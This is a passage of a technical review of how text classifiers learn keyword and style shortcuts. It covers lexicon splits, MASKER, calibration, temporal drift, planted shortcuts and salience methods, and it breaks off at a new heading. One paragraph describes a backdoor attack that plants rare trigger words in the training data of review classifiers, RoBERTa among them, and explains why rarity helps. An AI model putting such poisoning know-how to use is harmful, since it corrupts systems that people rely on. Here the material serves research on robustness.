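A high score on a lexicon split doesn't rule out a keyword shortcut. The split keeps a phrase such as "optical flow" out of the labelled training documents, but a current language model's pretraining text will contain it many times. The model could therefore label the test abstract correctly from that phrase alone.

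### Harder test documents

The drop in accuracy measures reliance on keywords only if the test documents of both splits are equally difficult, and they probably aren't. In the lexicon split of the abstracts, test documents average 140 words and training documents 162, while in the random split both average 153. Short documents are less likely to contain a keyword, so they tend to end up in the lexicon test set. They also contain fewer other clues, so even a classifier that didn't rely especially on keywords would lose some accuracy on them.

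A document that contains no keywords has no lines in the graph, so the procedure puts it in the test set. There could be many such documents, since each category has at most 150 keywords. They are likely to include the least typical papers in each category, which an expert might also misclassify. This may be a bigger problem than length. Sachan and colleagues did not test how well people classify these documents.

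The training set is also unusual because every document in a component with more than one point contains at least one keyword. A network can therefore fit the training documents largely by learning keywords. On the lexicon split of ACL IMDB, the networks learned the training data within one or two passes. The same network might depend less on keywords if it were trained on a random sample, in which many documents contain no keywords.

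The separate graphs for each category raise another doubt. "Social networks" is a test keyword for information retrieval. If that category's graph included only its own documents, the phrase could still occur in training papers from other categories, and the classifier would learn to treat it as evidence against information retrieval. This would make the test harder than if the phrase were new to the classifier.

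To help separate these explanations, researchers could train the BiLSTM on half of the lexicon test documents and test it on the other half. If it scored close to 68%, its accuracy on the random split, the documents would be no harder than others, and the change in keywords would explain the lost 21 points. If it scored only 50%, the difficulty of the documents would explain most of the loss, though the smaller training set would account for some of it.

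### Hiding keywords during training

Sachan and colleagues also tried to make the BiLSTM less dependent on keywords. Their first method, keyword anonymisation, finds keyword phrases with a bag-of-words classifier, using only the training set. It then replaces one randomly chosen word in each occurrence of these phrases with a placeholder. The placeholder gets a new random vector each time, so the BiLSTM can't learn to associate it with a category.

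Their second method, adaptive word dropout, finds the words during training. At each training step, the procedure computes a gradient for each word's vector, which indicates how the vector should change to reduce the current errors. Sachan and colleagues observed that keywords tend to have large gradients. They kept a running average A(w) of the gradient's size for each word w, and dropped the word from the input with probability

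P(w) = 1 − √(t / A(w)),

where t is a small constant such as 0.001. A word with an average of 0.004 then disappears half the time, and a word with an average of 0.1 disappears 90% of the time.

On the lexicon splits, anonymisation raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 2.2 points on the abstracts, 2.5 on the five-class reviews and 1.0 on ACL IMDB. Adaptive dropout raised it by 2.6, 3.7 and 2.9 points, and lowered it by less than one point on each random split. The gains were consistent but small, and even with adaptive dropout, accuracy on the abstracts was 18.1 points lower on the lexicon split than on the random one. The network may have kept relying on keywords because adaptive dropout hid them only some of the time, or the remaining gap may be mostly because the documents in the lexicon split are harder.

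The paper also tests two methods that use the unlabelled test documents to make the network represent training and test text the same way. Both reduced accuracy on all three lexicon splits.

### The two penalties in MASKER

Moon and colleagues applied a similar idea to pretrained transformers in 2020. They wanted to prevent both failures in their Apple example: high confidence on unrelated text that contains a keyword, and errors on relevant text that lacks it. Their method, MASKER, chooses keywords and then adds two penalties to the usual fine-tuning.

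They compared two ways of choosing the keywords. The one that takes less computation joins all the documents of a category into one and scores words by tf-idf across these combined documents. A word that occurs in every category gets a score of zero, and strings that occur in only one category tend to score high. In a collection of Amazon reviews of 50 kinds of product, this method selected "305" and "forerunner", apparently from the name of a running watch.

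The other way is to fine-tune an ordinary classifier first and add up its attention weights for each word over the training documents. This method yielded more general words, such as "watch" and "chips". With both methods, Moon and colleagues kept an average of ten keywords per category.

The first penalty, masked keyword reconstruction, hides each keyword in a document with a probability of 50%, and the model has to guess the hidden words from the rest. If x̃ is the document with some keywords hidden, the penalty is

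L_MKR = −Σ log p(kᵢ | x̃),

where the sum runs over the hidden keywords kᵢ. It is small when the model gives each hidden word a high probability. This is like BERT's original training, except that the program hides only keywords, so the model has to learn which contexts they appear in.

The second penalty, masked entropy regularisation, hides each word that is not a keyword with a probability of 90%. Little remains except the keywords, and the model should then be unsure of the category. For C categories and the reduced document x̂, the penalty is

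L_MER = Σ (1/C) × log[(1/C) / p(c | x̂)],

where the sum runs over the categories c. It is zero if the model gives all categories the same probability. With four categories, a model that gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each incurs a penalty of about 2.1.

The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_CE + λ₁ L_MKR + λ₂ L_MER,

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on the full document. Moon and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.001 for detecting unfamiliar text, and reduced λ₂ to 0.0001 for sentiment in a new domain.

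They also replaced the usual output layer. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so some category always gets a fairly high share. The new layer computes a separate yes/no probability for each category, and all of these can be low when a text fits none of them.

### Unfamiliar topics and unfamiliar reviews

Moon and colleagues first tested whether a classifier is less confident on out-of-distribution documents than on documents from its own collection, using the highest category score as its confidence. AUROC, which Wang and Culotta called AUC, is the area under the curve that plots the share of in-distribution documents above a confidence threshold against the share of out-of-distribution documents above it, for all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution document gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one.

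One MASKER experiment fine-tuned BERT on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and used sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, as foreign text. MASKER raised the AUROC for detecting the foreign text from 87.0% to 98.6%, its largest gain with BERT. RoBERTa had less room to improve, rising from 94.7% after ordinary fine-tuning to 98.2% with MASKER.

Sentences from film reviews differ from discussion posts in length and style as well as topic, so a classifier could reject them without handling the apple problem any better. A test within the Amazon reviews is closer to that problem. Moon and colleagues trained on a quarter of the product categories and treated the rest as foreign, so the foreign reviews had the same style as the familiar ones and shared many words with them. The AUROC rose from 78.5% to 85.5%, and accuracy on the familiar categories stayed at about 85%.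 When they trained on half of the categories, the AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 77.7%.

To test classifiers on text without the training keywords, the MASKER paper trains them on one kind of review and tests them on another. BERT, fine-tuned to classify food product reviews as positive or negative, scored 96.5% on food reviews and 77.3% on IMDB film reviews, a gap of 19.2 points. With MASKER, the gap was 10.9 points.

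Accuracy depends heavily on the direction of the transfer. An ordinary BERT trained on film reviews scored 92.9% on food reviews, only 0.6 points below its score on film reviews. Perhaps film reviewers rely more on general words of praise and complaint, while food reviewers use words specific to food, such as "stale" or "delicious".

### What the improvement proves about the original classifier

BERT may have lost 19 points because it relied on food words, since a method that discourages reliance on keywords recovered eight of them. One can test this explanation by comparing the full method with versions that leave out parts of it or hide other words. The table gives their accuracy on film reviews after training on food reviews. In the rows marked "random", Moon and colleagues used randomly chosen words in place of keywords.

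| Training | Words treated as keywords | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | none | 77.3% |
| New output layer only | none | 81.3% |
| New layer and reconstruction | random | 84.6% |
| New layer and entropy penalty | random | 84.6% |
| New layer and reconstruction | by attention | 79.3% |
| New layer and entropy penalty | by attention | 82.1% |
| New layer and both penalties (MASKER) | by attention | 85.6% |

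The new output layer alone accounts for about half of the improvement. The paper reports a gap of 12.2 points with that layer alone, but another column of the same table implies a food accuracy of 96.7%, which would make the gap 15.4 points.

With either penalty alone, random words worked better than keywords. Moon and colleagues did not try both penalties with random words, so the final point of accuracy may not come from the choice of keywords either. This experiment is poor evidence that ordinary BERT failed because of a few food words, because hiding any words during training may stop the network from fitting its training text too closely.

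The detection test on the Amazon reviews gives better evidence. With reconstruction alone, the AUROC was 83.3% for keywords chosen by attention and 80.5% for random words. With the entropy penalty alone, it was 82.6% and 81.5%, respectively. Only the choice of keywords differs within each pair, so it must explain the advantage. This suggests that the words chosen by attention had contributed to the original classifier's misplaced confidence, though the difference is only one to three points.

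Sachan and colleagues' remedies leave the same question open. They compared adaptive dropout with a network that drops no whole words, but not with one that drops as many random words. Better accuracy after retraining shows that the network could learn a more general rule from the data, but finding out which rule the original network used requires examining that network.

### Well-calibrated shortcuts

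Developers often use a classifier's confidence to decide which documents a person should check. The classifier should therefore be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) asked whether good calibration also means that a classifier has learned a reliable rule.

They measured it by the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences:

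ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. If 1,000 predictions all fall in one bin with an average confidence of 90%, and 850 are correct, the ECE is 0.05.

To look for shortcuts, Bihani and Rayz computed a salience score for each word, an estimate of its influence on the prediction. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each word along the way. They took the three words with the highest scores in each document. They also ranked words by

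LMI = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)],

which is PMI multiplied by how often word w and category y occur together. The extra factor prevents a single misspelled name from ranking near the top. When the most influential words in a document were also among the top 5% for the predicted category, they counted the prediction as cued by a shortcut.

They fine-tuned five transformers on eight tasks. On AG News, this method attributed 92.1% of ALBERT's predictions and 97.2% of BERT's to shortcuts, with the other three models in between, yet the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 for all five.

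The method counts good uses of a keyword along with bad ones, so the high percentages aren't necessarily alarming. One example is an item about Michael Phelps winning a gold medal and setting a world record in the 400 individual medley. A human reader would use the same words as the model to file it under Sports. When the influential words are strong evidence for the right category, the result doesn't show that the model would still choose that category if the document's other words supported a different one.

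One misclassified item reports that the United States will seek better ties with "oil-rich Venezuela" after President Hugo Chávez won a referendum. AG News labels it World, but a model classified it as Business. Bihani and Rayz attribute the error to words typical of another category, in this case presumably "oil". The item also contains "President", which they name as a typical World word, so it had keywords for both categories. A single example can't show how often this happens.

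They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their figures give this mixed support. On AG News, all five models have the same rounded ECE, so they can't be compared on calibration. On TREC, the set of short questions, BERT had the highest share of shortcut predictions (97.4%) and by far the worst calibration (ECE 0.39). On hate speech detection in tweets, the shares were about as high as on AG News, but the ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48.

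Low calibration error doesn't rule out shortcuts, because developers usually test a classifier on documents similar to its training data. Suppose 95% of the items containing "league" belong in Sports. A classifier that looks only for that word and assigns 95% probability to Sports whenever it occurs would be perfectly calibrated on those items. On a test set of stories about league finances, it would be just as confident but usually wrong.

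### News from later years

The vocabulary of news also changes without intervention by researchers. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested how classifiers trained on older text perform on newer text. One of their collections contains 63,907 headlines that the news website HuffPost published between 2012 and 2018. They kept only the 11 categories that occur in every year, trained DistilBERT on headlines through 2015 and tested it on later ones.

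On held-back headlines from the training years, the classifier's accuracy was 79.4%. On later headlines it averaged 70.4% and was 68.7% in the worst year. On the titles of arXiv papers in 172 categories, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 45.9%. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", which used to be common in computer security papers and later became more common in machine learning. The later papers still contain the keyword, but a classifier trained on the old papers has learned the wrong category for it.

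These losses are much smaller than the BiLSTM's 21 points on the lexicon split of arXiv abstracts. The experiments differ in text length, categories and network type, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the idea that a lexicon split is an extreme case, since most words for a subject survive from one year to the next.

Yao and colleagues selected collections on which accuracy dropped substantially over time, so the nine-point loss on HuffPost is not typical of news classifiers. They attribute such drops to changes in the style or content of current events. A change in how editors assign categories could also lower accuracy, and the accuracies alone don't show whether a drop came from that or from a change in vocabulary.

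They also tried methods for making classifiers more robust, including one that focuses training on the time period where the classifier does worst. None consistently beat ordinary training across their collections. The best average accuracy on later HuffPost headlines was 71.2%, less than a point above ordinary training. On arXiv titles, training on the years in chronological order helped more, raising accuracy to about 50%, probably because the classifier ended up closer to recent usage.

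New words may explain part of the performance loss in one study of online comments. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) describes moderation classifiers trained on comments from one four-month period and tested on other periods. Their F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later comments. The drop was much weaker on earlier comments, and in at least one case small or absent. The paper suggests that newer stories build on older ones and keep their vocabulary, so recent training text also contains many of the older words. It identifies the abrupt arrival of COVID-19, which brought hundreds of new stories and words, as a major cause of the decline for classifiers trained before the pandemic.

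Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether earlier changes in data can help a model handle the next one, using tasks that included news categories and academic papers. They trained successive versions of a model on successive periods, then either averaged the versions' weights or extended the trend in the weights into the future. No method consistently did better than using the latest version unchanged. This is unsurprising for keywords, because the weights of classifiers from 2018 and 2019 contain no information that "lockdown" will soon be common in every section of a newspaper.

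Current language models also perform differently on text from different years. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 dated collections, including the arXiv categories that Yao and colleagues used. They also tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on two of the collections. On newer material, both versions did worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites but better at answering questions about news. Newer text is therefore not always harder for a current model, although neither task is topic classification.

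Across the open models, recent scores predicted future performance better than old ones. Predicting a year's score from the previous year alone, instead of from the average of all earlier years, reduced the typical error by about a third. The AG News item about Venezuela dates from 2004, so high accuracy on such news may be weak evidence of how well a classifier sorts today's news.

Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model to sort reports of software vulnerabilities by their cause. Training on labelled reports from the most recent year gave an average accuracy 2.63 points higher in the following year than training on the same number of reports sampled from all earlier years. Newer reports may share more keywords with the following year's reports, but they may also describe more similar faults, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

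## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the data

Accuracy on newer or unfamiliar text can fall for several reasons at once, making it hard to tell how much of a drop comes from keywords. Planting a shortcut removes much of this uncertainty. Researchers choose a word or pattern irrelevant to the task and insert it into the training documents so that it predicts the label. They then prepare two versions of the test documents, one that keeps the link between pattern and label and one that breaks or reverses it. The versions are otherwise the same, so any gap in accuracy must come from the planted pattern.

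The researchers also know in advance that the planted word deserves no weight as evidence, because a program added it to a finished review. With a naturally occurring word like "league", nobody can say exactly how much weight it deserves as evidence for Sports.

A drawback of planting shortcuts is that they may predict the label more reliably than natural ones do. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attacker who plants trigger words in the training data of seven film review classifiers, from naive Bayes to RoBERTa. The attack worked better with words that were rare in the original reviews. For example, if an attacker adds a word to 100 negative reviews and it already appears in ten others, half of them negative, then 95% of the reviews containing it will be negative. If it already appears in 500 others, half of them negative, the figure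 will be only 58%. Experimenters who plant a new word usually start with no counterexamples of this kind, though many natural keywords have plenty.

### "Honestly" in customer reviews

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted several kinds of shortcut in three datasets. One contained Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, with 9,500 for training. For the simplest shortcut, they removed the word "honestly" from all the reviews and then inserted it according to the rating. They added it to no one-star reviews, 25% of two-star reviews, 50% of three-star reviews, 75% of four-star reviews and all five-star reviews. One test set used the same percentages. The other, which they call the anti-test set, reversed them, so every one-star review contained the word and no five-star review did.

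BERT scored 63.4% on the normal test set and 36.4% on the reversed one, averaged over five training runs. The best strategy for a classifier that used only the word "honestly" would be to predict five stars when it is present and one star when it is absent. That would score 40% on the normal set and 0% on the reversed one, so BERT was also using the rest of the review.

The 27-point gap shows that BERT learned the link between "honestly" and the star rating, but not that it gave the word more weight than the training data justified. Any classifier that followed the training data would have lost accuracy on the reversed set. In the training data, no one-star review contains "honestly" and every five-star review does. A classifier that learned this pattern perfectly would get every one-star and five-star review in the reversed set wrong, so it could score at most 60%.

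Zhou and colleagues also trained BERT on weaker versions of the link, multiplying all the percentages by 0.8 or 0.6 without changing the test sets. The gap shrank from 27.0 points to 8.5 with the 0.8 multiplier and to 2.8 with the 0.6 multiplier.

Word counts would not have predicted this. At all three strengths, 40% of the training reviews with "honestly" have five stars and none have one star, so the word's PMI with each rating doesn't change. Even at the weakest setting, the significance test that Gardner and colleagues proposed gives a z of about 27 for five stars. The strengths differ in what BERT can infer from the word's absence. At full strength, it can rule out five stars whenever "honestly" is missing, but at 0.6 the word is missing from 40% of the five-star reviews, and BERT has to recognise those by their other words. At that strength, it seems to have relied on "honestly" far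 less than the counts would have justified.

The strongest link between "honestly" and the rating also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews. BERT scored 54.0% on the unmodified test set after training at full strength, and 61.0% after training at 0.6. Ordinary reviewers seldom write "honestly", so the model trained at full strength probably predicted five stars too rarely.

### Countries, cities and writing styles

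"Honestly" is what Zhou and colleagues call an occurrence shortcut, which depends on the words in a text. Their other classes are style shortcuts, which depend on how the text is written, and concept shortcuts, which depend on what else it discusses.

They tried two more occurrence shortcuts. The first used 15 expressions with similar meanings, such as "to be honest" and "frankly speaking". The second used what they call category words, which are words for the same kind of thing and are unrelated to the category of a document. For the second, they began each review with "I wrote this review in", followed by a country or a city. Highly rated reviews usually named a country, and low-rated ones usually named a city. The training reviews contained 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test reviews 46 other countries and 40 other cities.

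BERT's accuracy still fell from 65.0% to 38.1% when the link was reversed. BERT must have treated the new names like those it had seen, presumably because pretraining had already taught it which names are countries. A pretrained network can therefore apply a shortcut to related words that never occurred in its labelled data, which is a problem for lexicon splits.

For the style shortcuts, a language model with 70 billion weights rewrote the texts in formal or casual English, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The table compares BERT with Llama 3, a language model with eight billion weights, after fine-tuning on the full-strength shortcuts. Each cell gives accuracy on the normal test set, then on the reversed one. The second collection contains short comments labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement.

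| Planted shortcut | BERT, Yelp | Llama 3, Yelp | BERT, emotions | Llama 3, emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4 / 36.4 | 72.6 / 67.0 | 91.4 / 20.3 | 83.9 / 49.3 |
| 15 similar expressions | 63.5 / 44.8 | 70.2 / 69.1 | 91.0 / 50.2 | 88.1 / 61.1 |
| Country or city | 65.0 / 38.1 | 71.3 / 69.2 | 91.5 / 33.7 | 88.1 / 87.3 |
| Formal or casual | 60.8 / 41.5 | 69.5 / 61.0 | 89.1 / 30.2 | 88.4 / 45.2 |
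| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4 / 33.3 | 65.5 / 55.6 | 73.7 / 18.7 | 74.8 / 17.6 |

Llama 3 lost less than BERT in nine of the ten comparisons, and the place names hardly affected it. But on the emotion dataset it lost 35 points when the shortcut was the word "honestly" and 57 when it was the authors' styles. The losses on this dataset may be larger because it has only 1,619 training items, and it is hard to learn the difference between joy and excitement from so few examples.

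Style remained a problem even when it was only weakly linked to the label. With the percentages multiplied by 0.6, BERT's score on the emotion data fell by 5.5 points when the shortcut was "honestly", 12.6 when it was formal or casual English, and 18.6 when it was the style of one of two authors. A style affects most of the words in a text, whereas "honestly" appears once. The rewriting may also have removed some of the emotion, leaving BERT with less to go on besides the style. Its scores on the normal test set suggest this, at 73.7% with the author styles and about 91% with the planted words. Zhou and colleagues accept that rewriting could have changed the correct label of some middling reviews.

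Zhou and colleagues planted the concept shortcuts in beer reviews, where the task was to rate the palate, or how the beer feels in the mouth. They attached a passage about either the aroma or the appearance, and made aroma passages more common alongside high palate ratings. Reversing this pattern lowered BERT's accuracy from 78.8% to 66.4%. In another version, every review had an aroma passage, and its aroma rating matched the palate rating. When the ratings no longer matched, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5%. A similar shortcut could arise in news classification if most of the training stories about technology firms also discussed share prices.

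### Model size and robust training

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger model isn't necessarily more robust. Their most dramatic figure is for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, whose score fell from 72.7% to 16.9% when they reversed the link with "honestly". This figure is probably best ignored. It appears to come from a single run, because the entry for the variance is a division-by-zero error from a spreadsheet. The same model also scored only 17.6% on unmodified reviews, when guessing would give 20%. The shortcuts based on authors' writing styles are better evidence. On the Yelp reviews, they lowered the 13-billion-weight model's score by 10.6 points and the seven-billion-weight version's by 5.6.

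The paper also tests three training methods designed to prevent shortcuts. One, A2R, selects the sentences that seem to determine the label and classifies the text from those. The place names barely affected it. It scored 50.5% on the normal Yelp test set and 50.1% on the reversed one, probably because each name was in a separate sentence that A2R could leave out. But selecting sentences can't remove a style, and when the shortcut was formal or casual English, A2R's accuracy fell by 29.8 points, compared with 19.3 for BERT. A2R was also much less accurate than BERT on the normal test sets. Another method, AFR, retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on rare kinds of example. Its accuracy still fell by 27.2 points when the shortcut was the word "honestly", about as much as ordinary BERT's.

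### Classifiers that model the whole text

Perhaps a different kind of classifier would depend less on shortcuts. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression or a fine-tuned BERT, learns only P(y | x), the probability of label y given text x. A generative classifier also models the text. It chooses the label with the highest value of

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y),

where P(x | y) is the probability of the text among documents with that label. Naive Bayes is a simple generative classifier. Since a generative model has to account for the whole input, one might expect it to be less dependent on one convenient clue, and some earlier studies, mostly on images, had reported that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

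Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper from Amazon. They began with artificial, non-text data. Each example had one useful number, some random noise and a misleading number that agreed with the label 90% of the time. They trained a discriminative network with 17,410 weights and a generative one with 18,440. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy with every amount of training data they tried. The generative network's accuracy fell close to chance as they added more noise. Two small transformers showed the same pattern.

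Part of the generative networks' failure may come from describing each number with a single bell curve, and have little to do with generative classification in general. For a given label, the misleading number has two clusters, one for the 90% of cases where it agrees with the label and one for the other 10%. If the curve matched these clusters, the number could never favour a label by more than 9 to 1. Single bell curves have no such limit, so an extreme value of the misleading number could overwhelm the useful one.

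In a test on real sentences, Kasa and colleagues planted a stylistic shortcut in film reviews. They had a language model rewrite positive sentences mostly in Gen Z slang and negative ones mostly in Shakespearean English. The match between style and sentiment ranged from 50% to 90%. The generative classifier was GPT-2, a language model similar in size to BERT. They placed the label before each training sentence, so GPT-2 learned to predict the words from the label. To classify a new sentence, it computed the sentence's probability after each possible label.

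When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training sentences, GPT-2's accuracy was close to zero on the worst of the four combinations of style and sentiment. BERT's was about 27%, also worse than guessing. The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models and says that the test styles were random, which is inconsistent with these results. With random styles, each combination would make up about a quarter of the test sentences, so a classifier that failed on one of them could score at most about 75% overall. The 90% would make sense if the test sentences kept the training link between style and sentiment, because a classifier that used only style would then score exactly 90%.

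The last test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. The shortcuts in this dataset are naturally occurring links between toxicity and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. The table gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Classifier | 30 million weights, no pretraining | 120 million weights, no pretraining | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
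| GPT-2, label before the text | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Masked model, label after the text | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

The models did much better with the label at the end. The network still learns to predict the text during training, but it classifies a comment by predicting only the label that follows. Kasa and colleagues call these versions pseudo-generative. In five of the six cases, they had better worst-group accuracy than BERT, so scoring the whole text under each label seems to do more harm than learning to predict the text.

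They also tested a GPT-2 with only 3.3 million weights, which scored 0% on its worst group. They describe this as complete failure on the hardest group, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 of 0.833 are what one gets by giving every comment the more common label.

The language experiments used a single random seed, and BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than the way they classify, as Kasa and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also planted a style rather than a keyword. A style can change the probability of almost every word in a sentence, which may mislead a classifier that adds up evidence from all of them. Generative classifiers might cope better with a single keyword like "league", which affects the probability of far fewer words.

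### Two features that always agree

In most of these experiments, the planted pattern predicted the label less reliably than the text itself did. If two features predict the label equally well in training, the data give no reason to prefer either. For example, if one category contains only Spanish computer code and the other only English prose, a classifier could learn to distinguish code from prose or Spanish from English. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which distinction it learned. A fine-tuned language model with 1.7 billion weights classified these texts by language.

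That example comes from an informal set of experiments on 37 features, including the passage's tone, whether it had a medical subject and whether it contained a planted word such as "walnut". The experimenters trained on 663 pairs of features, each in both possible combinations, and tested the model where the two features disagreed. They found that they could give each feature A a strength s(A) such that

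D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B),

where D(A, B) is the average log-odds in favour of the answer that A indicates. If the strengths were 9 and 4, for example, the difference of 5 would correspond to odds of about 150 to 1 for the stronger feature. This works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. For pairs left out when estimating the strengths, the ratings predicted the winner 92.4% of the time.

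The language of a passage and the replacement of letters with digits were among the strongest features. False claims and harmful advice were among the weakest, though a reader would consider them important. Planted words and strings affected the fine-tuned models more than their traces in the network's activations would suggest. Results with an inserted word may therefore exaggerate how easily a network picks up a natural keyword.

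A feature's strength depends partly on how it is paired with other features in the data. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the training runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

The experimenters also added passages in which the features disagreed and labelled them according to the weaker feature. The results depended on the number of these counterexamples, regardless of their share of the training data. If news classifiers behave the same way, a modest number of stories about league finances might weaken the link between "league" and Sports, even in a large collection.

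These results are less certain than the precise figures make them look. A person designed the experiments, and AI agents ran most of them. The designer thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but that the overall account was about 80% likely to be correct. The simple ratings also worked less well with six features at once, and an ordinary news item has far more.

### Testing salience methods on planted words

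A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts a classifier has learned may turn to salience scores, but the methods for computing them often disagree. For the same BERT classifier and the same film review sentence, one common method gave the name "Eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used planted shortcuts to check which methods find the words that matter.

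They worked with short film review sentences, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. To each collection they added 20% more examples, made by inserting special tokens into existing texts and setting the label according to the tokens. There were three rules:

- **Single token:** one token always means label 0 and another always means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a further token is also present.
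- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The two-token rules imitate expressions like "3 out of 10". Earlier researchers had found that BERT classifiers use such expressions instead of the rest of a film review. A "3" on its own doesn't indicate the rating, so Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from these rules into some ordinary texts without changing the label.

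They then checked that the networks had learned the rules. BERT and a bidirectional LSTM scored at least 99.7% on new texts whose labels depended on the tokens, while networks trained only on the original data scored 50%. The tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, so a reliable salience method should rank those tokens highest.

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. The gradient has as many components as the vector, and the method combines them into one score, for instance by taking the gradient's length. Another method, gradient times input, multiplies each component by the matching component of the word's vector and adds up the results. The two methods can give the same word very different scores. If the vector is (2, 0) and the gradient is (0, 3), the gradient's length is 3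 but gradient times input is 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Bihani and Rayz used, deals with a weakness of the plain gradient. When a classifier is already almost certain, a small change to a decisive word may barely affect the output. The method therefore averages the gradient over m small steps from a blank input b to the real input x. The score of word i is

(1/m) × Σ gradientᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)) · (xᵢ − bᵢ),

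where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to m, and the dot means multiplying matching components and adding them up.

LIME scores words without using gradients. It makes many copies of a text, hides random words in each and records the classifier's predictions. It then fits a linear model to these predictions and uses each word's weight in that model as the word's score.

The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for the short film review sentences. "At the top" means the top word for the single token rule and the top two words for the other rules. Each cell lists the shares for single token, token in context and ordered pair, in that order.

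| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 95% / 50% / 51% | 99% / 99% / 100% |
| Gradient times input | 100% / 76% / 92% | 29% / 58% / 31% |
| Integrated gradients, starting from placeholder words | 100% / 87% / 71% | 71% / 58% / 71% |
| LIME with 3,000 copies | 100% / 84% / 85% | 98% / 88% / 77% |

For BERT, the length of the gradient was clearly best, finding at least 87% of the planted tokens in all nine combinations of collection and rule. For the LSTM, this method typically found only one token of a pair, and it found only 37% of single tokens in the toxic comments. Gradient times input worked well for single tokens in the LSTM but poorly for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because connections let information bypass its layers.

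Small choices within a method also mattered. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced the score for single tokens in the short sentences with BERT from 99% to 41–43%, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. On full-length reviews, integrated gradients found 99% of single tokens with BERT's mask token as the blank input, but only 28% with the padding token, which normally fills unused space. Bastings and colleagues think unsuitable settings explain why another group's methods found only 12–13% of the single tokens planted in film review sentences.

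This casts doubt on the share of predictions that Bihani and Rayz attributed to shortcuts, but not on their calibration results. If integrated gradients ranked the wrong words highest, the method could have missed shortcuts or found some that BERT didn't use.

Even the best method for BERT doesn't show whether a high-scoring word such as "league" counts for or against Sports, because the score is the length of a gradient, which is never negative. Scoring words separately also doesn't show when two tokens matter only together or in a certain order. And every text has a top-ranked word, even when the classifier doesn't rely on a shortcut.

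Bastings and colleagues tested each network in a single run, using planted tokens that completely determined the label. A method that finds such tokens could still rank words badly in an ordinary sports report, where the evidence may be spread over "league", "season", "striker" and a dozen other words, and no correct ranking is known.

Someone looking for keywords in a news classifier should therefore test the salience method before relying on it. They can plant a few words in a copy of the training data, train the same kind of network on it and check which method ranks the planted words highest. They should include pairs of words, because gradient times input found all the single tokens for the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in context in full-length reviews. They can then use the chosen method to list the words that score highest across many real documents, including misclassified ones.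 A word like "oil" that keeps appearing in World items filed under Business would be worth testing further.

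## Changing words in the input to see what a classifier uses

A developer who suspects that "oil" made a classifier file the story about Venezuela under Business can change "oil-rich Venezuela" to "Venezuela" and run the classifier again. If the answer becomes World, the word made the difference, because the rest of the item stayed the same. This kind of change is called a counterfactual edit. This one leaves the correct label unchanged, but others deliberately reverse it.

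Word counts can't separate the effects of "league" and "season" if both occur in the same stories, but an edit can remove one word and leave the other. In the invented naive Bayes example, "The league sold shares to investors" got a 60% probability of Sports from "league" and "shares" alone. Replacing "league" with "group" lowers the probability to about 5% if "group" is equally common in both categories, so "league" caused the error.

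Edits can also mislead. Deleting "league" from "The league sold shares to investors" leaves "The sold shares to investors", and a network may react to the broken grammar. Replacing "league" with "bank" adds new evidence for Business, and in "League names new chairman" it changes the correct label. An edit can miss a shortcut too. If a network chooses Sports whenever it finds either "league" or "season", deleting one of them doesn't change its prediction for an item that contains both, even though the network depends entirely on those two words.

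### Shuffling the words

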